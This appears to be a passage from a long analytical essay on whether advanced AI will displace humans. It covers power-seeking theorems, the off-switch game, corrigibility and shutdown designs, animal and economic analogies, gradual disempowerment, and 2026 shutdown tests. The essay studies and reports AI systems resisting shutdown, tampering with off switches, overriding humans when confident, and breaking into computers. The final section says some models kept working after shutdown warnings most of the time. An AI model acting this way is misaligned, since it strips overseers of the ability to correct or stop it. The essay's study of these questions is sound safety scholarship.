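The counting argument treats every permutation of a reward function alike, but developers don't choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suspect that it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. In an online discussion of this line of work, Elstner noted that the theorems describe what happens when someone selects from a collection of possible agents. That is weaker than showing that a particular trained agent will seek power.

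Thorstad argues this with an example. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he had an even chance of becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more ways to reassign the values so that he prefers a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one. That likelihood depends on how he acquired his values, and the theorems don't model learning.

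His other objection is that the count depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep in various ways, that the agent can never leave. In the example with four doors, if the shutdown door leads to nine different dreams, then nine of the twelve outcomes are dreams, and three quarters of reward functions favour that door. Either designers can remove the threat by offering AI systems a Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent will regard all the dreams as much the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide to what it would do.

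A defender can answer that real goals are about things in the world, like chess games or sales of shoes, and no variety of dreams helps with those. This seems right, but it gives up the counting argument and goes back to Omohundro's. It also shows that training can make the problem worse as well as better. Companies train agents to finish tasks, and an agent can finish almost no task while switched off, so the goals that developers choose may favour staying on more strongly than random ones would. (Developers also train their models to stop when told, with results that the shutdown tests of recent years measure directly.)

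Gallow accepts random goals for the sake of argument and still finds little support for Bostrom. He assumes that we have no reason to expect an agent to like one possible world more than another, and that knowing how much it likes one world doesn't help us predict how much it likes the others. He proves that, under these assumptions, an agent facing a single decision is as likely to prefer any option A to option B as the reverse. He does find biases towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping present desires, and towards options that allow more choices later, but no general bias towards gaining resources or becoming more intelligent. For example, stopping to gather resources would only delay an agent whose sole aim is to bring someone milk from the shop as soon as possible. He also suggests that a disruptive agent might leave less to chance by ending its life than by protecting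 it.

His result about pairs of options is compatible with instrumental convergence, as the robot's doors show. The library, the workshop and the garden are each exactly as likely to beat shutdown as to lose to it, but three quarters of reward functions still favour avoiding shutdown, because doing so leaves three places to go. Gallow's bias towards having more choices later is much the same effect, so he and Turner disagree less about the mathematics than about what it implies. An agent that likes to have choices needn't take them away from anyone else, and wiping out humans would leave it with fewer others to interact with. But even the milk-fetching agent has some reason to avoid being turned off on the way to the shop.

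The bias towards keeping one's desires is also in dispute. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. When critics questioned how Gallow spreads probability over desires, he asked them which other distribution would make power-seeking likely. That is a fair challenge, because anyone who drops the assumption of random goals has to say something specific about what training produces.

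### What training leaves open

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to show in 2023 that trained agents are likely to avoid shutdown. Thorstad (2026) sets out their argument in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Training shapes an agent's behaviour only in the situations it visits during training. Suppose the agent later meets an unfamiliar choice between shutdown and a range of new states. For any reward function that favours shutdown there, another fits the training equally well but swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for some state the agent can keep returning to. A patient agent with this second function would avoid shutdown. Each additional state of that kind provides another such function, so if all these reward functions are equally likely, the probability that the agent accepts shutdown approaches zero as the number of such states grows.

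Thorstad disputes the assumption that they are equally likely. A person who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will not steal an albino snake just because she has never seen one before. Modern AI systems also learn general concepts such as theft and apply them to new cases, if imperfectly. This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast. But people have far more practice training systems to refuse theft than training superhuman ones to accept shutdown, and a system might apply a concept that is close to the intended one but doesn't match it.

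*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that if humans rate no state of a finite world as perfect, training that tolerates a mistake about even one state can leave the agent with a goal that leads to the worst outcome. One of its examples is a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which makes four possible outcomes. People value them at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the crash, 0. The trained agent agrees on the first three but values the crash at 1, so a powerful optimiser with those values will crash the trains every time.

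The theorem shows that such a goal can exist, but not how likely training is to produce it. It would be strange for sensible training to produce an agent that shares human views on every ordinary timetable but also strongly prefers collisions. The result is more useful as a warning about strong optimisation, and Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit it, such as a *quantilizer*, which picks from the best few per cent of actions instead of always choosing the very best.

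These replies don't answer Thorstad's main objection, which is that a reason to avoid shutdown leads to the loss of humanity's future only if the agent cares so little about anything else that it would disempower everyone to stay on. He thinks modern language models make this less plausible, because they understand instructions in context. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everybody tumours to test drugs. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, by now an old model, and it refused on moral grounds. That shows the model could identify the right answer, but a system can identify what people want without being motivated to do it. On balance, the theorems give fairly good reason to expect resistance to shutdown as a natural failure, but only weak reason to think it nearly certain.

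### The off-switch game

Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley looked for an agent with a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found one by making the agent unsure of its own objective. In their model, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human. It wants whatever is best for her but doesn't know U. It can act at once without consulting her, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

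Suppose she judges perfectly. She allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0, written max(U, 0). The robot compares averages over its uncertainty, and E[·] stands for such an average. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U, its average is at least E[U]. It is never less than 0 either, so its average is at least 0. Putting these together,

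E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of waiting and the right side is the value of the better alternative. Waiting is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The human's decision gives the robot information about what she wants. A robot that treats shutdown as a random event gets no such information, so it has no reason to wait.

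People don't judge perfectly, however. Let the action be worth +10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad, let p be the robot's confidence that it is good, and let the human make the wrong call with probability e in either case. Then

- acting at once is worth 10p − 20(1 − p);
- switching off is worth 0;
- waiting is worth 10p(1 − e) − 20(1 − p)e.

If a robot is 60% sure that its action is good, acting is worth 6 − 8 = −2, so its best alternative to waiting is to switch itself off for 0. If the human errs with probability e, waiting is worth 6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e. This is above 0 when e is below 6/14, or about 43%, so the robot will defer to a human who is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

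If the robot is instead 99% sure, acting is worth 9.9 − 0.2 = 9.7, and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, where e is the human's error rate. The robot defers only if 10.1e is less than 0.2, so e must be below about 2%. If the human makes mistakes more often than that, the robot's best move is to act without her.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Best alternative to waiting | Defers while the human's error rate is below |
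|---|---|---|
| 60% | Switch itself off | 43% |
| 80% | Act at once | 33% |
| 90% | Act at once | 18% |
| 99% | Act at once | 2% |
| 99.9% | Act at once | 0.2% |

The pattern is clearest when a good action is worth +1 and a bad one −1. Waiting is then worth p − e and acting is worth 2p − 1, so a robot that leans towards acting defers exactly when e is less than 1 − p, meaning that the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot. The pattern also holds for other payoffs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds less reason to defer when the robot is too certain and knows that the human is irrational.

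### When the agent judges better than its overseer

This weakens the hope that uncertainty would keep a superintelligence deferential. As the capability gap widens, the system becomes surer of its judgement and has better grounds for thinking that people are mistaken, so its incentive to defer fades just when people would most want to rely on it. The game is also the best formal argument for matching AI's intelligence, since the robot keeps deferring for longer to people who make fewer errors. But people would have to improve a lot. In the table, the tolerable error rate falls tenfold as the robot's certainty rises from 99% to 99.9%.

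The human only has to recognise whether the robot's proposal is bad for her, though, not match the robot at everything. She may know things about her own wishes that the robot doesn't. That advantage could outlast her advantage in chess or engineering, but it won't help her judge a plan whose consequences she can't follow.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a robot is sometimes right not to defer to humans. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. If a superintelligence wanted what was best for people and its confidence was justified, the people it overruled would be better off on average by their own standards, though they would no longer have the final say. But the game assumes the robot has good intentions, which is in doubt under premise 2. A robot that is certain of the wrong objective has no reason to defer to humans.

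Overconfidence does similar harm. Suppose the human errs 20% of the time and the robot is 99% sure of its actions. If its confidence is justified, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 7.88, so waiting lowers the value of each decision by 1.82. If its actions are really good only 60% of the time, acting is worth −2 and waiting is worth 3.2, so waiting raises the value by 5.2. A designer who puts the chance of such overconfidence above about 26% should want the robot to wait, but the robot, going by its own beliefs, will prefer to act. Making it artificially unsure would help, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that extra uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also note that a robot with other ways to learn what people want might disable the switch first, find out, and then decide.

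### Designs for deference at any ability

An agent would be safer if its deference to humans didn't depend on who judges better. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong, presents designing such an agent as a research problem. In Thorstad's list of their criteria, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

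One of their approaches was to make the agent indifferent to shutdown by adjusting its rewards. If a robot expects a reward of 100 for carrying on and 0 after shutdown, the designer gives it a bonus of 100 for shutdown, so it gains nothing by resisting. But the robot then has no reason to cooperate either, even if that only means spending a minute repairing a broken switch or leaving the switch in place when it is in the way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarize the finding by saying that the robot is, at best, indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

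*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalises the negative part of this work. It considers worlds in which an agent can take an OFF action, which pays nothing from then on, and a REWIRE action, which permanently replaces its rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any it could otherwise earn. It proves that no single reward function can make an agent that maximises total reward satisfy all the corrigibility criteria in every such world. Part of the difficulty comes from assuming that the agent counts the rewired reward as a gain. A chess robot that judged rewiring by its present goal would not count it as a gain, but it would still have a reason to avoid OFF, since it can't play chess while switched off. Designers could avoid the result by keeping obedience separate from the task and always ranking it first, but such an agent may sacrifice any amount of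 useful work for a tiny improvement in obedience, and they would still have to define obedience.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In 2024 he proved from six assumptions that an agent will tamper with the button if it prefers either shutting down or continuing to run. Five of the assumptions are fairly standard conditions on rational choice, and the sixth is that the agent doesn't care about the act of tampering itself, only about what follows. For example, suppose someone will press a robot's button with probability 50% if the robot does nothing. The robot can cut this to 10% by blocking the button or raise it to 100% by pressing the button itself. It will block the button if it prefers its prospects without shutdown, and press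 it if it prefers shutdown.

Thorstad thinks this assumption fails in the cases that matter. His dog drops revolting things it finds in the street when he tells it to, even though it would rather eat them. An agent that people have asked to stop can likewise take the request as evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, and it may also care about doing as people ask. The off-switch game shows that this evidence gives the agent less reason to stop as its judgement overtakes theirs. A desire to respect people's wishes needn't weaken in that way, so it could in principle survive any capability gap. Thornley worries that nobody knows how to reliably train an aversion to tampering. Thorstad replies that his dog sometimes disobeys him without making him fear for his life, and that imperfect alignment is likewise a much smaller failure than ignoring an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

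Thornley's solution is to design agents that have preferences between two futures only if both are the same length, so they never prefer a longer life to a shorter one. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tested a version in 2026 on small simulated agents that collect coins on a grid and can extend the game by pressing a button. The researchers rewarded the agents for choosing randomly between short and long games while playing each as well as possible, and the agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

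Thorstad objects that this carries a high "safety tax". If a short game offers one coin and a long game offers ten, an ordinary agent extends the game and collects ten, while one that chooses at random averages 5.5. The random agent still gets the top usefulness score, because the test compares it only with the best possible play in a game of the same length. The more coins the long game offers, the greater the loss. Thorstad is right about the arithmetic, but people who want the long game could extend it themselves, and Thornley set out to build an agent that won't fight for extra time. More seriously, collecting coins on a grid gives little evidence about systems that could understand and work around their own training. Indifference to lifespan also doesn't stop an agent from doing harm while it is running.

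*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) reverses the chess robot's argument by giving the system shutdown as its goal. The shutdown button sits outside an inner sandbox, so a system able to break out will press it and turn itself off, ideally before it is capable of anything worse. Greater ability then makes shutdown more likely. The paper sketches an informal theorem that people following this plan would never create an AI with dangerous capabilities. The theorem assumes that designers anticipate every dangerous capability when they build the inner sandbox, that abilities don't leap from harmless to dangerous in one step, and that the system really has the goal of pressing the button. A system with this goal might also learn to misbehave so that people turn it off sooner, which is why Thornley asks for agents that don't try to cause shutdown either. Even if the plan works, the valve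 only gives a warning, and the developers might respond by building a stronger sandbox and carrying on.

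## Gorillas, infants and horses: does the more intelligent party always displace the other?

Nobody has tried these designs on a machine much more intelligent than its makers, so people who predict displacement mostly argue from precedent. They point to gorillas, whose survival now depends on human decisions, and to horses, which lost their work to engines. Intelligence explains less of either outcome than premise 4 requires. But the horse comparison raises a separate worry, that humans could lose their deciding role even if no AI escapes.

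### Gorillas

Bostrom and Russell both use gorillas to argue that a more intelligent species gains control over a less intelligent one, and Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) calls this the "gorilla problem". The ancestors of gorillas and humans diverged roughly ten million years ago. Humans became much more intelligent, and they now decide what happens to gorillas. They took over gorilla habitat because they wanted farmland, which didn't require hating gorillas. The mountain gorilla population has recovered from about 680 in 2008 to more than 1,000 a decade later, but only because people chose to protect it.

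Musk also compares humans to animals that can live well without controlling the more intelligent party. In October 2026 he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that lasting human control is not feasible. According to Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), a Chinese digest of the interview, he expects a superintelligence to treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without actively ruling them. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that he has also said humans will be "like pet Labradors".

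The gorilla comparison shows that a species can lose control over its future without a war, but it is weaker evidence that intelligence alone causes this. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for nearly all of that time people were few and posed little threat to gorillas, even though human brains were already about their present size. Farming, large populations and knowledge built up over many generations made the difference, and an unarmed person who meets a gorilla in a forest still can't control it. This isn't very reassuring about AI, though, because a company can copy a trained system as often as its computers allow, and every copy starts with everything the original learned. AI could therefore gain numbers and shared knowledge far faster than humans did.

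A bigger difference is that gorillas didn't make humans. People can shape an AI's motives, test it in confinement and decide not to build more like it, while gorillas could do none of this with early humans. Premise 2 depends on whether people will do these things well enough, which the comparison with gorillas doesn't help to answer.

### What a baby controls

Hinton's own counterexample is a mother and her baby. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he called this the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, and he proposed building something like maternal instincts into AI.

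The baby gets its way by crying, which takes no cleverness, because evolution has given its mother a strong wish to stop the crying and see the baby thrive. Relatives and the law add some pressure, but she remains under the baby's influence mainly because she doesn't want to be free of it. This is a good reply to premise 3, because if a restraint consists of what the abler party cares about, a wider capability gap gives that party more ways to remove it but no reason to.

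"Controlled" is too strong a word, however. The baby gets milk and comfort, and the mother decides where the family lives and which medicines the baby takes, over its loud objections if necessary. She resembles the self-driving car that won't let a toddler switch it off. If Hinton's plan worked perfectly, humans would be safe and well looked after, and they would still have lost their deciding role. (Babies also grow up and take charge of their own lives, which Hinton's plan doesn't promise.)

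It is also unclear how to build the instinct into AI. For many millions of years, natural selection has favored parents whose care kept their infants alive, yet some parents still abandon or kill their children. AI developers train mostly on people's ratings and on finished tasks, which could produce something that resembles care in the situations they tested. Unlike evolution, though, developers can aim for a particular disposition, look for failures and train again.

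### Parasites, owners and armies

Less intelligent parties steer more intelligent ones more often than Hinton's remark suggests. *Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled parasite that can complete its life cycle only inside a cat. Infected rats lose some of their fear of the smell of cats, which makes them easier to catch. The rat's far greater intelligence doesn't protect it, because the parasite changes what the rat fears without affecting its reasoning.

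Developers have similar access to an AI system. They can change the numbers inside it, and with them its inclinations, without having to persuade it. But the parasite has only narrow control over a rat, making it bolder around cats. It also evolved alongside hosts that change slowly, whereas AI companies replace their models every few months and only partly understand what their adjustments do.

Shareholders direct managers who know far more about the business than they do. A retired teacher who owns shares in a chip-maker couldn't run one of its factories, but she has other skilled people to protect her interests, including auditors, judges, and rival managers who want the job. Share options also tie the managers' pay to the value of her shares. These protections sometimes fail, as when Enron's executives hid the company's debts until it collapsed in 2001.

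Much of this would need changes to work for AI. A manager fears dismissal because he wants money and a career, but an AI system may want neither, and threatening it with shutdown could give it a reason to resist. Auditing would be easier to adapt, because people could use some AI systems to check others. That would work only as long as the checkers didn't side with the systems they checked.

Governments also command armies that could quickly overthrow them. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. Yet many countries have gone for generations without an attempt, even though their generals are much better at fighting than their ministers. An officer who plans a coup needs thousands of people to go along with it, and each of them has family among the citizens, depends on the state for pay and might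 report him. Civilian governments are safer because it is hard to get that many soldiers to agree on treason. Copies of one AI system might agree much more easily, since they would have the same goals and reason in the same way.

The weaker party never wins by matching the stronger one's ability in these cases, which counts against premise 5. The most promising restraints on AI seem to be those that depend on its motives. Law and superior numbers protect people mainly because those who enforce the rules are about as able as those who might break them.

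### Test scores and power

Among people, intelligence predicts power only loosely. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018), Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer studied more than a million Swedish men who had taken military service tests at 18, some of whom later ran companies. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. Chief executives ranked higher, in the top 5%, on a measure that combined cognitive ability with height and personality. Swedish politicians also score above average, according to *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017) by Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues, but doctors score higher still and have less political power.

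These results refute the idea that the most intelligent person in a group ends up in charge. They are much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because the whole range of human intelligence is narrow. Height is a poor guide to who scores most among professional basketball players, but any of those players would beat a team of five-year-olds. Similarly, differences in intelligence could matter little within a species but a great deal when the gap is large.

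### Can minds be ranked on one scale?

The idea of a large gap assumes that minds can be ranked by intelligence. Kelly (2017), a technology writer who helped found *Wired*, rejects this assumption in *The AI Cargo Cult*. He points out that a squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human can do, and that zoologists have no measurement for ranking a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus. He concludes that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

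Kelly is right that no single scale of intelligence exists, but displacement doesn't require one. Humans decide what happens to forests even though squirrels are better at finding acorns and gorillas are better at wrestling. An AI system would need to be far ahead only in the abilities that bring power, such as planning, persuasion and writing software. Kelly also expected trade-offs to prevent any one system from outperforming specialised systems at everything. That prediction has held up poorly, since general-purpose models now prove new theorems, write most kinds of software and draft contracts.

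Kelly's objection to "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress, is more convincing. He replies that cells grow at their own pace however clever the biologist is, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Taking over an economy is also partly physical work, because mines, power stations and factories take years to build. This makes a sudden takeover harder and gives people more time to notice one. The need for physical work is less of a safeguard if the system can persuade or pay people to do the building, as human managers already do.

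The philosopher Shannon Vallor objects instead to the word "superhuman". In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), she recalls asking Bengio how a machine without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. She thinks the label teaches people to undervalue themselves. She agrees with Bengio, however, that unpredictable AI systems in defence and critical infrastructure are dangerous and need better governance. Her objection doesn't refute the prediction, because a system can take control without being more than human in her sense, and *Toxoplasma* has no empathy either. A very capable system without moral intelligence is also more worrying than one that has it.

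*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, rejects the picture of AI as a separate species and compares it with electricity and the internet. If that is right, gorillas are the wrong precedent. But technologies also displace, and the usual example is their displacement of horses.

### Displacement without an escape

Humans could lose control of their future even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make this argument in six steps:

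1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees it.
2. People keep these systems on course in two ways: by deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and by doing the work the systems can't run without.
3. If AI does the work, people lose the second kind of influence and much of the first.
4. Some of these systems already reward things that are bad for people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
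5. The systems affect one another, so a company that grows rich on AI can use its money to shape the law.
6. In the end humans can't command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps can't even feed themselves.

Most of the argument depends on the second step. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Shops sell coffee because people want it and have wages to buy it with. Governments also need people to pay taxes and staff the police and army. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which need their citizens less and are under less pressure to listen to them. A ruler with an automated army would no longer have to worry that soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd. Harmful ideologies have also depended on people, and those that ruined their believers tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep spreading such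 an ideology even after its believers were gone.

Competition is supposed to stop people from turning back. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose to one that doesn't, and governments face the same pressure from rival governments. *Marx, Keynes, and A.I* (Ganz, 2026) discusses *The AI Layoff Trap*, an economic model in which firms automate too much even though they can all foresee the harm. Suppose ten firms can each save $100 by replacing a worker, and each replaced worker's lost spending costs every one of the ten firms $15. A firm that automates gains $85, so it goes ahead. When all ten do it, each saves $100 but loses $150, so every firm ends up $50 worse off.

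In that model, a basic income doesn't remove the incentive to automate too much, but a tax on automation does. In the example, a tax of $90 per replaced worker would turn the firm's gain of $85 into a loss of $5. So the trap depends on rules that a government can still change while people control the government.

A government could also tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues think this would protect people's living standards but leave them with less power. A government that relies on taxpayers has to keep them productive and reasonably willing to pay, but one that hands out money made by machines has leverage over the recipients.

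Disempowerment needn't look like a disaster. In *relative* disempowerment, people are richer than ever, but their share of all spending and decisions shrinks towards nothing. *Absolute* disempowerment is worse, because AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, making food and housing unaffordable while the economy booms by the usual measures.

### Horses and the one-dollar hour

The United States had about 21 million horses and mules in 1900 and about 3 million in 1960, according to Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015). The number of horses had grown sixfold between 1840 and 1900, even as railways and telegraphs spread, because horses were still needed to carry goods to and from the station. Once engines could do that too, there was too little work left that justified the cost of feeding a horse, even though horses were as strong as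 before.

The same could happen to wages. Suppose an AI system and a person can each answer ten customer letters in an hour, and an hour of the system's time costs one dollar. If companies can buy as much computing as they like at that price, nobody who only cares about getting the letters answered will pay a person more than a dollar an hour. A working year of 2,000 hours would then bring in at most $2,000. If the system can do the person's hour of work in six minutes, the most a person could earn drops to ten cents an hour.

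The result changes if computing is scarce. Suppose every computer is busy and each hour of computing earns $200 in drug research that no person could do. Using that hour to answer letters would cost $200 in lost research, so an employer who needs the letters answered would rather pay a person anything up to that amount. Economists call this *comparative advantage*. A person who is no better than the machine at anything can still find work, because the machine is more valuable in other uses.

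In general, if an extra hour of computing costs c, and in that hour AI does as much of the task as a person does in k hours, the most a person can earn per hour is

c / k.

When computing is scarce, c is what the hour would have earned in its best other use. In the example, k is 1, and c falls from $200 towards $1 as companies build more data centres. Comparative advantage therefore ensures some wage, but not necessarily one that people can live on. The economic historian Gregory Clark made the same point about horses in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). Horses could always have kept their jobs at some wage, but that wage was too low to pay for their feed.

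The ceiling doesn't apply where customers want a person. Few people would pay to watch robots play football just because they played it better, and some would prefer a human priest or nurse. It also doesn't apply to work that machines can't yet do, which still includes a lot of physical work. Unlike horses, people can also earn income from sources other than wages, such as shares, and can vote on how to respond to the machines. Horses never had a deciding role to lose, so the comparison with them is good evidence about pay but much weaker evidence about power.

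### How much time institutions buy

The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a reply from Ball, who heads "strategic futures" at OpenAI. He says that five or ten years ago, people who expected AI to take over would have predicted far more joblessness from today's systems than has appeared. This is a fair point against anyone who expected quick displacement, but it is poor evidence about the end of the process. A count of horses in 1900 would also have shown no sign of trouble, and Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages first rise and then collapse, before AI can do every task. Wages likely rise at first because people become more valuable in the jobs that still need them.

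Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a more general answer in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of that transformation will depend on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may find drugs faster, but clinical trials will still take years. They also say AI does far better on tasks with easily checked answers than on open-ended ones, and that expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers leading AI agents produced in their tests. They criticise both AI company leaders and some of the industry's harshest critics for assuming that a superintelligence would overcome every obstacle.

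This argument is convincing about speed, but it is less clear that slow institutions change the eventual outcome, because competition rewards whoever gets round the delays. Kapoor and colleagues want to remove some of these delays, such as needlessly slow drug testing and resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Their main hope is that people will use the time available to reform institutions and make society more resilient. Kulveit and colleagues also want to strengthen human influence, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

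Norway gives some support to the optimists. It found large oil reserves in 1969 and became very rich from them but remained a democracy, probably because its parliament and courts were already strong. Pensioners are another encouraging case. They do little paid work, but they vote and own property, and politicians take great care not to upset them. Neither case is a full test, because Norway still needs its workers and pensioners rely on laws that working people enforce. But both suggest that rights can outlast the economic need for the people who hold them, at least for a while, which weakens the third of the six steps.

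*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another assumption, that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people steadily lose power. That assumption could be wrong. If millions of workers lost their incomes, they might vote to tax data centres or ban some uses of AI long before they were powerless. A collapse in consumer spending would also hurt the companies that pay for AI research. Gradual disempowerment still seems a real danger, and neither side has ruled it out.

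### Handing over by choice

People might also choose to give up their role as decision-makers. In November 2026, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters draw an analogy to self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show these cars are safer than human drivers, requiring a human to drive leads to more deaths.

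Suppose an AI system answers a yes-or-no medical question correctly 99% of the time and a doctor 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 10,000 cases they will disagree about 590 times, and the system will be right in 495 of those. A hospital that always lets the doctor decide will make 400 more mistakes than one that always follows the system. After a few years of such results, people will see the doctor's right to overrule the system as a danger to patients.

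But the hospital can count its mistakes only because it eventually learns who was ill. A government can't score its budget this way, because people disagree about what a good budget would do. Someone has to choose the aims before anyone can measure whether AI meets them. Someone also has to judge the results afterwards, which gets harder as the capability gap grows. The safety record of self-driving cars is therefore a good reason to let AI drive, but it does little to support letting AI choose speed limits.

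Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar distinction in his reply to Mills's article. He called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, and said society should never trade self-determination for efficiency or security. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his complaint that the article failed to distinguish AI governing society from AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of adopting slogans about human control without changing what they build. Axios, which published the article, stood by it.

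Mills had based her account partly on Amodei's own words. In February he said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his reply didn't address his earlier remarks. The comment about safety fits his distinction between tasks and government fairly well, but the one about distributing resources doesn't, because that is much of what governments do.

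Wang and Altman oppose a handover too. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman want the leading companies to agree on limits to how far AI outstrips people. Yet all of these companies sell systems that take over more and more tasks, and enough tasks can add up to a handover. Anthropic said that Claude, its AI model, wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September. If a system writes the code, runs the tests and recommends the next design, the people who approve its work may still have the authority to reject it but no longer know enough to judge when they should. Amodei accepts part of this, and says that companies may need to slow or stop when AI helps to build its successors without adequate human supervision. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within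 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

A handover is safest while people can reverse it. A city that stops using self-driving buses needs some drivers left, and a ministry that stops using an AI adviser needs officials who can still write a budget. Keeping such people costs money every year and seems wasteful until something goes wrong, so competition discourages it.

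Musk has moved towards welcoming an AI successor. In August 2014 he tweeted his hope that humans are "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, as Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recalls. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and is then no longer needed. By October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), he was presenting that role as a possible success if it spread superintelligence beyond Earth, although he still warned about AI's dangers. This is a judgement about whether displacement would be good, and it is no evidence that displacement is unavoidable. People could accept that judgement if they care mainly that intelligence spreads through the universe, but not if they care who makes the decisions.

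Others accept a handover because they see no alternative. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a man at a large AI company who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule everyone. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought superintelligence was unstoppable, and he considered AI rule much better than his worst fear, that everybody might die. In a Harvard lecture published as *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) calls this attitude the industry's "silent consensus" and rejects it. He says people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree that it is good. The belief can be self-fulfilling, because engineers who think nothing can stop a handover have little reason to design against one. Ball admits that he may be wrong, and says many basic principles of liberalism may have to go if companies run entirely by AI start to outcompete those run by people.

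## Shutdown tests and the breakouts of 2026

In 2026, AI systems from four companies got into computers without permission. These breakouts, along with laboratory tests of whether models accept shutdown, are the most direct evidence so far on premise 2 (AI will have goals that restraints obstruct) and premise 3 (greater intelligence is enough to remove the restraints). Restraints failed repeatedly, once within a day of repairs. But the systems were mostly trying to finish assigned work, and people could still switch them off.

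### The maths quiz

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave thirteen leading language models a list of maths problems. Each model worked as an *agent*, meaning it could run commands on a computer as well as write text, and it used a command to fetch each problem. Partway through, it received a warning that the next fetch would trigger a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

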